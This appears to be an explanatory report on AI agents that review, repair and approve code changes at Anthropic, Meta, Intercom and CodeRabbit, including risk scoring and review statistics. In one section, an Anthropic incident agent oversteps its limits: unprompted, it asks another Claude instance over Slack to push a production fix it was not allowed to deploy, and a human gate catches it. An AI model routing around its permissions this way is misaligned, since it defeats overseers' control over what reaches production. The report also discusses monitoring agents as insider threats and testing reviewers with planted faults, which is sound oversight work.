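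When someone opens a pull request, several review agents examine it, each with one narrow task and access to records of past incidents. Clinton prefers this to a single agent with a long list of instructions. He argues that narrow agents don't spread their effort too thinly, that one can catch what another misses, and that they don't share biases and blind spots.

The last claim is doubtful, because the reviewers on the Claude Code team are all versions of Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a blog post on the team's October account, paddo (2026) searched his own logs for cases where a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of the 51 cases. One developer's logs are weak evidence. He may have asked for a second opinion mainly on changes that worried him, and another pass by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.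 GitHub's test found a much smaller gain from adding another company's model. Still, narrow instructions and separate sessions probably don't remove the blind spots that come from the model itself.

Every automated approval is logged with the signals and reasoning behind it, so after a failure the company can find out why the software approved a change. The log also records each agent's actions and its messages to other agents. The security team treats agents as a possible insider threat, with alerts for improper behavior. Clinton insists that human accountability is still central.

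People also read a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. This is the only control here that can regularly reveal faults in changes no one complained about. Clinton doesn't give the size of the sample. Wang says Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, went from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Reading 1% of those would mean reading more than 300 changes a day.

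With this weighting, a dangerous change that the software wrongly rates as harmless gets an automated approval and is also unlikely to enter the sample. A company can reduce this problem by picking part of the sample at random, regardless of the rating. Anthropic also tests for rules that must never break, such as "user A can never read user B's data", and this testing triggers further manual reviews. The tests help most when a change looks routine but affects something important.

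New review agents start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, a looser use of the term than usual because their comments are visible. A person has to approve the comments until the agent has earned trust. Meanwhile, the security team tries to slip malicious changes past the agent. These planted faults partly solve the problem with Wu's 100%, because the testers know how many there are. If they plant 40 and the agent finds 34, it missed 15% of them. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they think of, and a real attacker or a confused agent may introduce others.

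Each agent has its own single-purpose account with only the permissions it needs, so it doesn't inherit an engineer's rights, unlike the shop's agent, which inherited Priya's. Agents also write code on remote machines that can reach only approved internet addresses, so an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions has few places to send stolen data.

### When one agent asked another to push a fix

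When an alert signals a problem in a live system, one of Anthropic's agents reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes writes a fix. It isn't allowed to put the fix into production. Clinton lists its permissions as creating documents, posting in company channels and reading the logs.

After a model upgrade, the agent used Slack to contact another Claude instance that could write code, and asked it to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A person caught the attempt at a review gate, which Clinton says worked as designed.

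The agent needed only its permission to post messages, because one of the readers was an agent with more power. An administrator looking only at the first agent's account would have concluded that it couldn't change code. The upgrade also mattered, because the agent's permissions had been safe enough in practice while the older model didn't use them this way. Clinton concludes that a company should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. Those limits have to account for every other agent it can reach.

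The episode is good evidence for requiring human approval for some changes, but it raises a concern about changes that don't need it. If the fix had been in the lowest risk tier, automated reviewers might have been the only check on it. They look for faults in the code, and the fix may have had none. A reviewer who sees only the diff can't tell whether the agent should have requested the fix at all.

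Anthropic still lets its agents talk to each other, and Clinton says they now routinely do so on Slack. He advises companies that allow this to make agents use the same channels as people, where staff can see the requests.

### What the numbers count

Anthropic has published several easily confused figures on how much code Claude writes. According to a June company report summarised by the news aggregator goargulaainews.web.app (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The table also includes January figures from Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*.

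| Published figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 70–90% of code written with Claude Code's help | Teams across Anthropic, January 2026 | Anthropic |
| Merged pull requests per engineer per day up 67% | Anthropic, as use of Claude Code grew, reported in January 2026 | Anthropic |
| More than 80% of merged code written by Claude | Anthropic, May 2026 | goargulaainews.web.app |
| About 80% of merged code written by Claude | Anthropic, August 2026 | Clinton |
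| About 90% of code written by Claude | Claude Code only, October 2026 | Wang |
| Merged pull requests more than doubled | Claude Code only, June to September 2026 | Wang |
| Reverted share of pull requests down more than 40% | Claude Code only, June to September 2026 | Wang |

O'Reilly reports that Claude writes 90% of the code across the whole company, which may be the Claude Code figure applied too widely. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure quality. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate productivity and that pull requests are an incomplete measure of speed.

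The last two rows come closest to testing the review practice. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long a change waits for a person. It wants these numbers to fall, but only if reverts and incidents don't rise. Otherwise, Wang explains, the team has only moved people's work from reviewing to repairing. The reverted share fell, which is good news by this standard.

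All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) repeats the merge and revert figures, attributing them to the company without confirming them. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the launch text, in which Anthropic says Claude's review is "one layer of a broader process".

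That caveat matters because a lot changed in those months. Claude Tag had just launched, the team was moving to a new model that could complete many features from a single request, and the team improved its tests and its tools for undoing mistakes. Better code from the agents could have lowered the share of changes that were reverted even if the review process had stayed the same. To separate these effects, the team would need to randomly assign similar changes to the old or new process and compare the results.

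The number of reverts probably rose too. Merges more than doubled, so the share reverted had to fall by more than half to keep the number of reverts level. Anthropic said the share fell by "more than 40%", and would presumably have said "more than half" if it could. As a hypothetical example, if the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5% of them, it reverted 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, a 40% smaller share, it reverted 60. Users experience the number of faults, not the share, so the product may not have felt any more reliable to them.

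The kind of change can also affect the reverted share. If Claude Tag opens hundreds of pull requests that correct wording or fix small bugs, the share falls even when the difficult changes are as faulty as before. Splitting one large change into five small ones also lowers the share, because a single fault then leads to one revert in five pull requests. Time may matter too, because when the team published the figures on 15 October, a change from June had had more than three months to cause trouble and one from late September only a few weeks.

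Engineers can also deal with a fault without a revert, either by merging a correction on top of it, which they call fixing forward, or by turning off a feature flag. The Claude Code team does both and puts much of its new code behind flags, so growing use of flags could lower the revert rate while the number of faults stayed the same. The rate also counts a broken icon and a serious data leak as one revert each, and leaves out any fault that nobody has found. The team also watches incidents because faults can get past all of these layers, as Claude Code's quality regressions in 2026 showed.

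Neither measure can show whether engineers still understand the product. In the AI Codecon talk, Wu said the team still expected engineers, for the time being, to understand every line an agent wrote. She considered this the only way to prevent unknown security holes and to respond quickly when something breaks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October the team was saying nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Both statements can be true, because an engineer can understand each change without knowing the whole codebase, which few people do on any large project. But when the bot is the only reviewer, no colleague learns about the change by reviewing it.

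## Claude Code Review and Claude Ship: how a bot reviews, repairs and approves changes

Anthropic sells customers much of the system its own engineers use. The review bot, Code Review, came out in March 2026 and can only comment. On 23 November Anthropic added two agents in beta: PR Steward, which repairs pull requests, and Claude Approvals, which can approve them. It calls the three together Claude Ship. If a team turns on GitHub's automatic merging and writes a permissive enough policy, a change can go from pull request to merge without a person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

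### How the bot reads a change

Suppose the online shop's coding agent adds a £3 gift-wrapping option to the checkout page. When the pull request opens, Code Review starts several agents at once. Each reads the diff and the surrounding code and looks for a different class of problem, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*. One agent identifies a possible bug in which a discount code now also reduces the wrapping charge. Another identifies a possible crash when the basket is empty.

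These findings are still only suspicions, so other agents try to disprove them by checking each against what the code does. Here, a checking agent might discover that customers can't open the checkout page with an empty basket, and drop that finding but keep the discount problem. The bot then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity, comments on the relevant lines and posts a summary for the whole pull request. It uses more agents for large or complex changes.

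Each finding has one of three labels: "Important" for a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that was already in the codebase. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave an example of a pre-existing bug from TrueNAS, which makes open-source storage software. While reviewing a change to encryption code, the bot found an older mistake nearby that silently wiped the stored encryption keys on every sync.

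By default the bot looks for bugs that would break the live system and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team that relies on tests has to tell the bot to check for them in `REVIEW.md`, for example with a rule that every new feature needs a test. The same file can hold facts that a colleague would know but the code doesn't show. If the shop noted in it that some printed vouchers contain a space, the bot would have a fair chance of catching the "SPRING 20" fault.

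`REVIEW.md` can also tell the bot what to skip, and Anthropic's suggestions include generated files and "machine-authored branches". Skipping those branches makes sense when the author is a program that only updates version numbers, but a carelessly worded rule would exempt everything a team's coding agent writes. In August, Anthropic's *Code Review* page described the file as the highest-priority instruction for every reviewing agent, overriding the defaults. By October, most of the agents received it alongside the default guidance, which may make a bad rule less damaging.

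Code Review always reports a "neutral" result on GitHub, even when it makes an Important finding, crashes or runs out of time, so it never blocks a merge. A team that wants to block merges on Important findings can write a script that reads from the result how many there are. The script must distinguish a review that found nothing from one that never finished.

### What the March figures measure

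Before Anthropic used the bot, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. The bot reported issues on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

The rise from 16% to 54% shows that the bot comments much more often than Anthropic's reviewers did. Anthropic didn't define "substantive" or report how many of the comments led to a fix. In one case Anthropic described, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The bot marked the change as critical, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem.

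Like Cisco's human reviewers, the bot finds fewer issues per line in long changes, although it can't get tired. It averages 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines, which is fewer than 7.5 per thousand lines, and 0.5 in changes of under 50 lines, which is more than ten per thousand. The figures don't show whether long changes have fewer faults per line or the bot misses more of them, so it would be unwise to assume that agents can stop splitting their work into small pull requests just because a bot reviews it.

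The figure of less than 1% is the easiest to misread, because it covers only false alarms. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Suppose a month of changes contains 300 faults, and the bot posts 101 findings, of which 100 are real. Engineers mark the other one as incorrect, which is just under 1% of the findings. The bot's precision is 99%, but its recall is only 33%. The 200 faults it missed don't affect the figure, because engineers can mark only the findings that the bot posts.

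Clinton estimates that automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This is also a recall figure, though for unusually hard bugs. *The 80% Threshold* (2026) lists the same figure from a June Anthropic report. The estimate was made in hindsight, and an engineer would still have had to read the bot's comment and act on it.

Even as a measure of false alarms, the figure depends on how often engineers rate findings. Each comment in the product has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. If Anthropic's engineers had rated only one finding in ten and called 9% of those wrong, they would have marked 0.9% of all findings as incorrect. The announcement doesn't include the share of findings they rated.

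Anthropic uses customers' ratings to tune the bot. This should reduce false alarms, but the easiest way to avoid a thumbs-down is to post only the findings most likely to be right, which leaves out some real faults. The step that tries to disprove findings can also discard real faults that are hard to confirm. Missing some faults may be worth it to avoid false alarms when the bot advises a careful human reviewer, because people stop reading a bot's comments if they are often wrong. Catching most real faults matters much more when the bot approves changes, because a person may not read the code afterwards.

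### What a review costs

A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reported that some developers doubted busy teams could afford that price when Anthropic launched the product.

For the earlier team of ten engineers, the price is high but not absurd. With agents, they produce 40,000 lines a day. At 200 lines per pull request, that is 200 pull requests, which cost $4,000 a day to review at $20 each. People would need 100 hours to read the same code, so the bot costs $40 for each hour a person would have spent reading. If the bot also reviews every new push, and each pull request gets three reviews in total, the bill could reach $12,000 a day.

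Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, built its own reviewer, whose reviews cost much less than Anthropic's. It uses up to seven specialised agents, covering areas such as security and documentation, and another to coordinate them. According to ZenML's *AI-Orchestrated Code Review System at Scale* (2026), a review took a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $1.19 on average. In its first month the system ran about 131,000 reviews on 48,000 proposed changes, or 2.7 reviews and roughly $3.25 per change. Without figures for the share of bugs each system finds in the same code, nobody can tell what benefit Anthropic's reviews provide for the extra money.

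Administrators can now choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository and set a monthly spending limit. Once a team reaches its limit, the bot skips reviews and posts a comment explaining why. A team that produces far more code than it planned may lose automated review in the last week of the month, when its human reviewers are already behind.

### PR Steward: repairs without approval

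The author of a pull request usually has more work to do after opening it. A test might fail, the reviewer might leave comments, or someone else might merge a change that alters the same lines differently, creating a conflict. Osmani finds it more productive and enjoyable to leave these interruptions to an agent, because he can stay focused on something else.

PR Steward does this work for customers. It responds to failed checks, conflicts, and comments from Code Review, other companies' bots or colleagues. After each push, it posts a note on what it changed and how to undo it. Developers can direct it by mentioning `@claude` in a comment, or stop it with `@claude stop`. It can't approve or merge anything, according to Help Net Security.

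In the gift-wrapping example, PR Steward would read the finding about the discount, change the code so that the discount no longer reduces the wrapping charge, and push the correction. Code Review might then find something else in the new version. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026), an article produced with AI assistance, reports that one such exchange at Anthropic ran for more than 50 rounds overnight before the developer stopped it. At the listed average price, 50 reviews would cost a customer between $750 and $1,250. Anthropic suggests a rule in `REVIEW.md` that limits every review after the first to Important findings, so that a small fix doesn't go through repeated rounds over style.

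A repair agent that keeps editing until the reviewer has no more comments can still leave in every fault the reviewer is unable to detect, and each repair can add a new one. These faults are a bigger problem than the cost of the loop. A person who approves the change after ten rounds should read the final version rather than rely on the long list of resolved comments.

### How Claude Approvals reaches a decision

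Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes the product as a check on pull requests that reports who still has to approve. A team keeps a policy file in the repository that sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. For each pull request, Claude Approvals applies the strictest matching rule and counts the approvals, then posts the result as a check and a comment. If the policy allows it, Claude also submits an approving review.

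This differs from CODEOWNERS, where GitHub uses the last matching line and a misplaced line can cancel the protection above it. When the strictest rule applies, the order of the rules doesn't matter, but exceptions are harder to write. If the shop required one person's approval for the whole repository, that rule would presumably cover the help pages too, even if another rule let Claude approve them.

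Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so an agent's edit to it has no effect until someone merges it, as with CODEOWNERS. The merge that first adds the policy file needs particular care because it activates Claude Approvals in a connected repository. Anyone who can merge that file can therefore turn the product on, unless an administrator has disabled it.

The policy can also depend on Code Review's findings or on classifiers, which the team writes as instructions in ordinary language. For example, a classifier might check whether a change affects how customers log in. The team can decide whether the author of a change counts towards the required number of approvers. It can copy the Claude Code team's own tiers of no, one or two approvals, or set different numbers.

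The result of Claude Approvals is only informational until an administrator makes it a required check in GitHub's branch protection, after which it can block a merge. A pass doesn't remove any requirement that GitHub already enforces, such as a code owner's approval.

Anthropic recommends that most customers begin in observe-only mode, its name for shadow mode. The reason for caution is that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to Anthropic's launch text, quoted by ITPro. Claude Approvals has no base charge, but a policy that relies on Code Review triggers a paid review even in observe-only mode, and classifiers also cost money.

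### Three changes under one policy

Put into plain English, a policy for the shop might look like this:

| What the change affects | People who must approve | May Claude approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages | None | Yes, if Code Review has no Important findings |
| Ordinary product code, including general settings | One, other than the author | No |
| Login and payments code | Two | No |
| The policy itself, CODEOWNERS, `REVIEW.md` and other instructions to agents | Two | No |
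| Anything that a classifier judges to affect login or payments | Two | No |

Suppose an agent corrects a help page that gives customers 14 days to return an item when the shop allows 30. Code Review reports no Important findings, Claude approves the change, and GitHub merges it automatically. If the agent typed 60 by mistake, the same thing would probably happen, because the page would still load correctly and the bot can't check the number unless someone has written the returns policy in the repository. The shop might then have to accept returns for 60 days.

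With the shop's current settings, though, GitHub wouldn't merge the fix until an engineer approved it, because the first line of the CODEOWNERS file makes the engineering team the owner of everything. To merge help-page changes without an engineer, the shop has to remove the owner from those pages. But Anthropic's advice on separation of duties is to give every path a human owner, so a customer has to choose, for each folder, between following that advice and letting Claude approve changes alone.

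Anthropic's example is also a documentation fix. A customer misunderstood a page about which data an administrator's key could retrieve, and a product manager asked Claude Tag whether anyone was already correcting it. Claude Tag opened a pull request, Code Review found nothing that should block it, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening. A documentation reviewer had also signed off, which is one more layer of review than the shop's policy would require. Help Net Security doesn't specify whether that reviewer was a person.

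In the gift-wrapping change, an ordinary feature, Code Review finds the discount fault and PR Steward repairs it. Claude Approvals then reports that one person still has to approve. Under the shop's policy, that person shouldn't be Priya, because she asked the agent for the feature. Whether the software excludes her may depend on which account opened the pull request, as with GitHub's own rules. The shop can test this in the same way.

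The colleague who approves the change has an easier job because the bot has already removed one fault. They can spend their time on questions the code can't answer, such as whether the warehouse has agreed to wrap anything. But they may wrongly assume that the bot has checked everything else.

For example, an agent might respond to complaints about frequent logins by changing one number, so that customers stay logged in for 30 days instead of 30 minutes. The line is in the login folder, so two people must approve the change, however small it is and even if the bot's review finds no problems. One of them may ask what happens when a customer logs in on a shared computer in a library.

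If the number were in the general settings file instead, the path rule would require only one person to read the change. The classifier could detect that the change affects login and raise the requirement to two people. If it failed to, one person would still read the change.

The shop's classifier can only add human reviewers. A classifier that let a change skip human review because it seemed to alter only wording would be riskier, since a single wrong judgement would remove the last human reviewer. *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) argues that classifiers should add reviewers but never remove them. The Claude Code team doesn't follow this rule completely, because a classifier chooses its tiers and the lowest tier needs no human approval.

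Mawer thinks the idea of Claude Approvals is sound but objects to the permissive starter policy because it leaves the files that steer agents unguarded. The fourth row of the shop's table addresses this problem. An edit to `REVIEW.md` looks like documentation, so a policy that treats every text file as harmless would let Claude approve a change to its own instructions.

If one pull request contained both the returns correction and the login change, the strictest rule would require two people to review all of it. To get the help page merged quickly, an agent has to submit it separately, which also gives the two reviewers less to read.

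### What rival bots may do

GitHub sells close equivalents to all three parts of Claude Ship, although it divides the work differently.

| Task | Anthropic | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on faults | Code Review | Copilot code review |
| Repair the pull request | PR Steward | Copilot's command-line tool |
| Give an approval that can count | Claude Approvals, in beta, where the policy allows | Copilot code review, in preview, off by default |

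Copilot's repair command works through comments, conflicts and failed tests, and repeats until none are left. It pauses between passes to let the tests finish. According to GitHub's *Manage pull requests*, it doesn't merge the result. Anthropic and GitHub both keep the repairing agent from merging its own repairs, but their customers can still combine a repairing agent with one that approves changes.

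CodeRabbit and Cursor's Bugbot also review pull requests automatically. A team using any of these products should check whether the bot can submit an approving review and whether the team's GitHub settings would count that approval. A bot that only comments can start approving after an update, as Copilot's did in September.

Comparing the bots' accuracy requires each bot's precision and recall on a set of changes with known faults. The figures from GitHub's test of AI reviewers are for recall only, and GitHub sells one of the products, so the figures are a weak basis for choosing between the bots.

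### When Claude reviews Claude

When Code Review came out, a developer quoted by InfoQ objected that "Claude is writing the code and Claude is reviewing it" and said this fell below the minimum safety standard. The worry is that the reviewer may miss a mistake for the same reason the author made it, because both are copies of a model trained on the same data.

Anthropic answers that the reviewers work separately and have narrow tasks. A coding agent that has spent an hour on the gift-wrapping feature has a long record of its own reasoning, including any wrong assumption it made early on. A reviewing agent with a fresh context starts without that record and has to work out what the code does by reading it. If it is looking only for security holes, it also has less reason to accept the code just because the feature works.

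This should help with errors specific to one session, but much less with blind spots that all Claude models share. Suppose each of five reviewing agents has a 30% chance of spotting a fault. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Now suppose that half of all faults are invisible to every Claude model, and that each agent independently spots 60% of the rest. Each agent still catches 30% of all faults, but the five together catch only about 49%, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 50%.

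Results from paddo's logs and GitHub's test differ on how much a reviewer from another company would help. A team can easily try one, since Claude Ship also accepts code written with other companies' tools.

Giving the reviewer information that the author ignored may help more. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a hypothetical change to an insurance company's website, in which a panel requests data every time the page redraws. The code looks fine in the diff, but one reviewing agent compares the change with the project's written plan, which requires the panel to store the data because the system behind it can handle only 50 requests a second.

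That agent catches the fault even if it is the same model that wrote the code, but only if someone wrote the limit down correctly. If a coding agent also drafted the plan and got the limit wrong, and nobody who knew the system read the plan, the reviewer would compare the code with the wrong number.

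## Meta and Intercom: sorting changes by risk before a person reads them

At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, coding agents' output has grown faster than reviewers could keep up with. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines per diff merged by a person rose by 106% over one year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and coding agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both rises apply to the same work, each developer produces about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

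Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that sorts diffs by risk and merges some of them without human review. It relies on a risk score that Meta first built for a different purpose.

### A risk score for code freezes

Around Black Friday, Meta used to stop most code changes, because a fault would affect more users and fewer engineers were at work to repair it. At first, release engineers decided what could still go out. Later, experts listed risky folders and Meta froze every diff that touched one, even if it only edited a comment. By 2024, Meta was using a statistical model to decide which diffs to freeze. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) lists the facts the model used to predict whether a diff would cause a severe incident, including the number of files changed, whether those files had been involved in an incident before,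 whether they belonged to a critical service, and how many diffs the author had merged.

That model couldn't read code, so Abreu and colleagues trained a language model on past diffs, some of which had caused severe incidents. The language model reads a diff's title, test plan and code, and answers 1 for risky or 0 for safe. Meta can rank diffs by a score based on the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar model with an adjustable cut-off. A high score can block a change, call for another reviewer or only produce a warning.

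Abreu and colleagues tested the models on about 181,000 diffs from 2023 and the 305 severe incidents they caused.

| Diffs held back | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back the half of all diffs that the language model scored as riskier still missed 11.5% of the incidents, or about 35. The other half had roughly one incident per 2,600 diffs, compared with one per 335 in the riskier half. So the score sorts diffs well, but some severe incidents still come from the safer half.

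Meta (2025) says that during one event in 2024, the score let it merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". People had still reviewed those changes, and the score affected only when they could be merged. In RADAR, the score also helps determine whether a person has to review a change.

### What RADAR merges unread

RADAR's rules depend on who or what wrote the diff. Much of the automated work comes from RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine jobs such as removing dead code. RACER follows runbooks, each a set of prepared instructions for one kind of change.

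| Author of the diff | What the author must have | Usual risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A script that makes the same fixed edit everywhere | Approval of the script itself | None |
| A script that uses a language model | Approval of its configuration | Safest 20% |
| A RACER runbook | A clean 60-day record | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks |
| A person | A suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation | Safest 5% |

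A clean record means no production incidents in 60 days, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged diffs to judge by. Each runbook also has a daily limit, from 10 to 2,000 diffs. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks only that one. Meta excludes runbooks with the word "test" in their names, so that agents don't change tests without a person checking.

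Every diff except those from the fixed scripts then has to pass three layers of checks. First, fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley law on company accounts, and anything that needs extra reviews. The risk score comes next. Finally, a reviewing model reads the diff and classifies each edit as safe, such as removing dead code or adding a log message, or as a risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. The diff passes only if the model places every edit in a safe class, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the diff to a person. Approved bot diffs wait for a set time before merging, so someone can still reject them.

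People's own diffs can pass at two levels. At the first, the author may merge immediately and a colleague reads the change afterwards. The second is stricter, and diffs that pass it need no later review either. Organisations within Meta can change the thresholds, and one has relaxed the score threshold for bots so much that it effectively relies on the reviewing model alone.

### How safe the unread diffs were

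RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other diffs. They also report a "330%" reduction in the median time to close a diff, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of about 70%.

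RADAR selects diffs that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so the incident figure doesn't show that nobody needed to read them. In the 2023 test, people reviewed both halves, and the safer half still had about an eighth of the riskier half's incident rate. RADAR often selects from a smaller and safer group, then rejects anything that its reviewing model flags as risky. For a fair comparison, Meta would have to send a random half of the diffs that RADAR approves to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs at random.

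Experts examined the incidents, and a footnote appears to report that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is believable for rare and subtle faults, but the experts were presumably judging their own company's system. The rates also count all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Any of those that were never merged couldn't have caused an incident, so counting them makes the rates look better.

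During the rollout, Meta moved a risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. RADAR now approves 60% of eligible diffs. Without the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, it is hard to know how much the change increased approvals or whether it let more faults through.

### Intercom's automated approvals

Intercom, which sells customer service software, has simpler published rules. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in the company's two main codebases, and a bot approves just over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. The bot evaluates about 60% of pull requests, so it approves roughly a third of the ones it evaluates.

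Several agents share the review. One checks whether the description explains the problem, another checks whether the code matches the description, and others look for logical errors and safety problems. They also trace a change's effects through the rest of the code. In a trial on old pull requests, the bot flagged a one-line wording change. Engineers assumed it was a false alarm, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

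Intercom's bot refuses to approve a change that is too large, too complex or too broad, and the author has to split it. Any engineer can ask for a human review of any change. Whoever ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it. But Intercom doesn't name any files or folders that always need human review, so outsiders can't tell whether the bot may approve changes to billing or login.

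For audits, Intercom labels each pull request the bot approves and keeps the comments, decision, test results and merge record. Before expanding the system, it worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that this evidence meets information security standards including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Intercom argues that the evidence is the same whether a person or a bot approves. The online shop couldn't simply copy this, because it has to follow PCI DSS, which Intercom doesn't mention.

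Intercom reports that its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%, or about two-thirds per deployment. The bot approves only a fifth of the changes, and downtime also depends on how fast engineers repair a fault, so this good result reflects the company's whole way of working. Merged code takes an average of 12 minutes to reach production. According to Intercom's *The safety of speed*, the new version starts serving customers about two minutes after a deployment begins and runs on most servers within six. A fast release process makes it easier to undo a fault that shows up immediately, but it helps less with a fault that takes an hour to appear. Downtime figures also exclude faults that don't interrupt the service, such as a wrong refund.

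Intercom's pilot covered just over 100 pull requests, and engineers reverted none of them. The sample was too small to show much, because at Intercom's 0.53% revert rate for AI-written backend code, 100 changes would produce no reverts about 59% of the time. The rate for backend code that people wrote was ten times higher, at 5.39%, but comparing authors gives little evidence about who should approve changes. If agents write nearly everything, engineers may be writing only the hardest or most urgent changes, which would fail more often whoever reviewed them.

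### CodeRabbit makes skipping review a privilege

CodeRabbit, which sells a review bot, ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, described the policy to Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, another person has to review that engineer's changes until their record improves. Meta applies a similar rule to its runbooks.

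The rule gives engineers a reason to be honest about risk, which is useful because they often have information about a change that a classifier lacks. But faults are rare, so an engineer's record depends partly on luck. Suppose a careful engineer's changes are faulty 1% of the time and a careless one's 3%, and each ships 50 changes unread. The careless engineer still has about a 22% chance of having no faults, and the careful one has about a 40% chance of having at least one. The rule could also lead engineers to fix their faults quietly instead of reporting them.

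Sorting changes by risk works only if a company knows who introduced each fault, and few companies do the tracking this requires. In a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, only 22% said their organisation tracked escaped defects (those found after release).

### What sorting could save

The numbers in this example are invented. A company makes 1,000 changes, of which 600 are low risk and 400 are high risk. Of the low-risk changes, 3 (0.5%) are faulty, and of the high-risk changes, 16 (4%) are faulty. Reviewers catch half of the faults in the changes they read.

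| What people review | Low-risk faults that escape | High-risk faults that escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, catching 50% | 1.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| High-risk changes only, catching 50% | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| High-risk changes only, catching 70% | 3 | 4.8 | 7.8 |

Skipping review of the low-risk changes eliminates 60% of the reviews and lets 1.5 more faults through. If reviewers spend the freed time on the high-risk changes and catch 70% of the faults there, fewer faults escape than when people review every change. They need to catch at least 59% to keep the number of escaped faults from rising.

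Any company can work this out by multiplying the share of faults that are in the changes people read by the share of those faults that reviewers catch. In the last row, the high-risk group contains 84% of the faults and reviewers catch 70% of those, so they catch 59% of all faults, compared with 50% when they read everything. A bot can improve the result by checking the unread changes. If it caught one of the three low-risk faults, the totals in the last two rows would fall to 10 and 6.8.

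### When the sorting is wrong

Now suppose the classifier wrongly rates 100 of the 400 high-risk changes as low risk. Nobody reads them, so their 4 faults go undetected, as do the 3 in the truly low-risk group. Reviewers catch 70% of the 12 faults in the remaining 300 high-risk changes and miss 3.6. In total, 10.6 faults are missed, more than if reviewers read every change. The scheme loses its advantage once the classifier misrates about 60 of the 400.

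*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested a classifier on past changes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. The classifier flagged 79% of the changes that caused incidents and missed the other 21%. Of the changes it flagged, 93% had caused incidents. If people read only the flagged changes, they would have to catch about 63% of the faults there to match a team that reads everything and catches half. Reviewers may manage that, because only about 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents, so they would have few flagged changes to read. The classifier hadn't yet run in shadow mode during live events, and it may do worse there than on past data.

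Scores like Meta's can also underestimate the risk of skipping review, because the model learned from diffs that people had reviewed. Suppose engineers often make mistakes in a certain kind of small change, but reviewers nearly always catch them. Those changes rarely cause incidents, so the model learns to rate them as safe. Once people stop reviewing those changes, the mistakes reach production. Meta can detect this if it keeps monitoring the unread diffs, and the reviews that some colleagues do after a merge should help.

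People are not reliable sorters either. In the survey that Kerner describes, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

### Small changes with large effects

Intercom's size limit makes changes easier to check and undo, but it doesn't limit the damage they can do. The shop's 30-day login change, for example, altered a single number. An agent can also split a large redesign into ten small pull requests, each of which looks harmless to a bot that reviews them one at a time.

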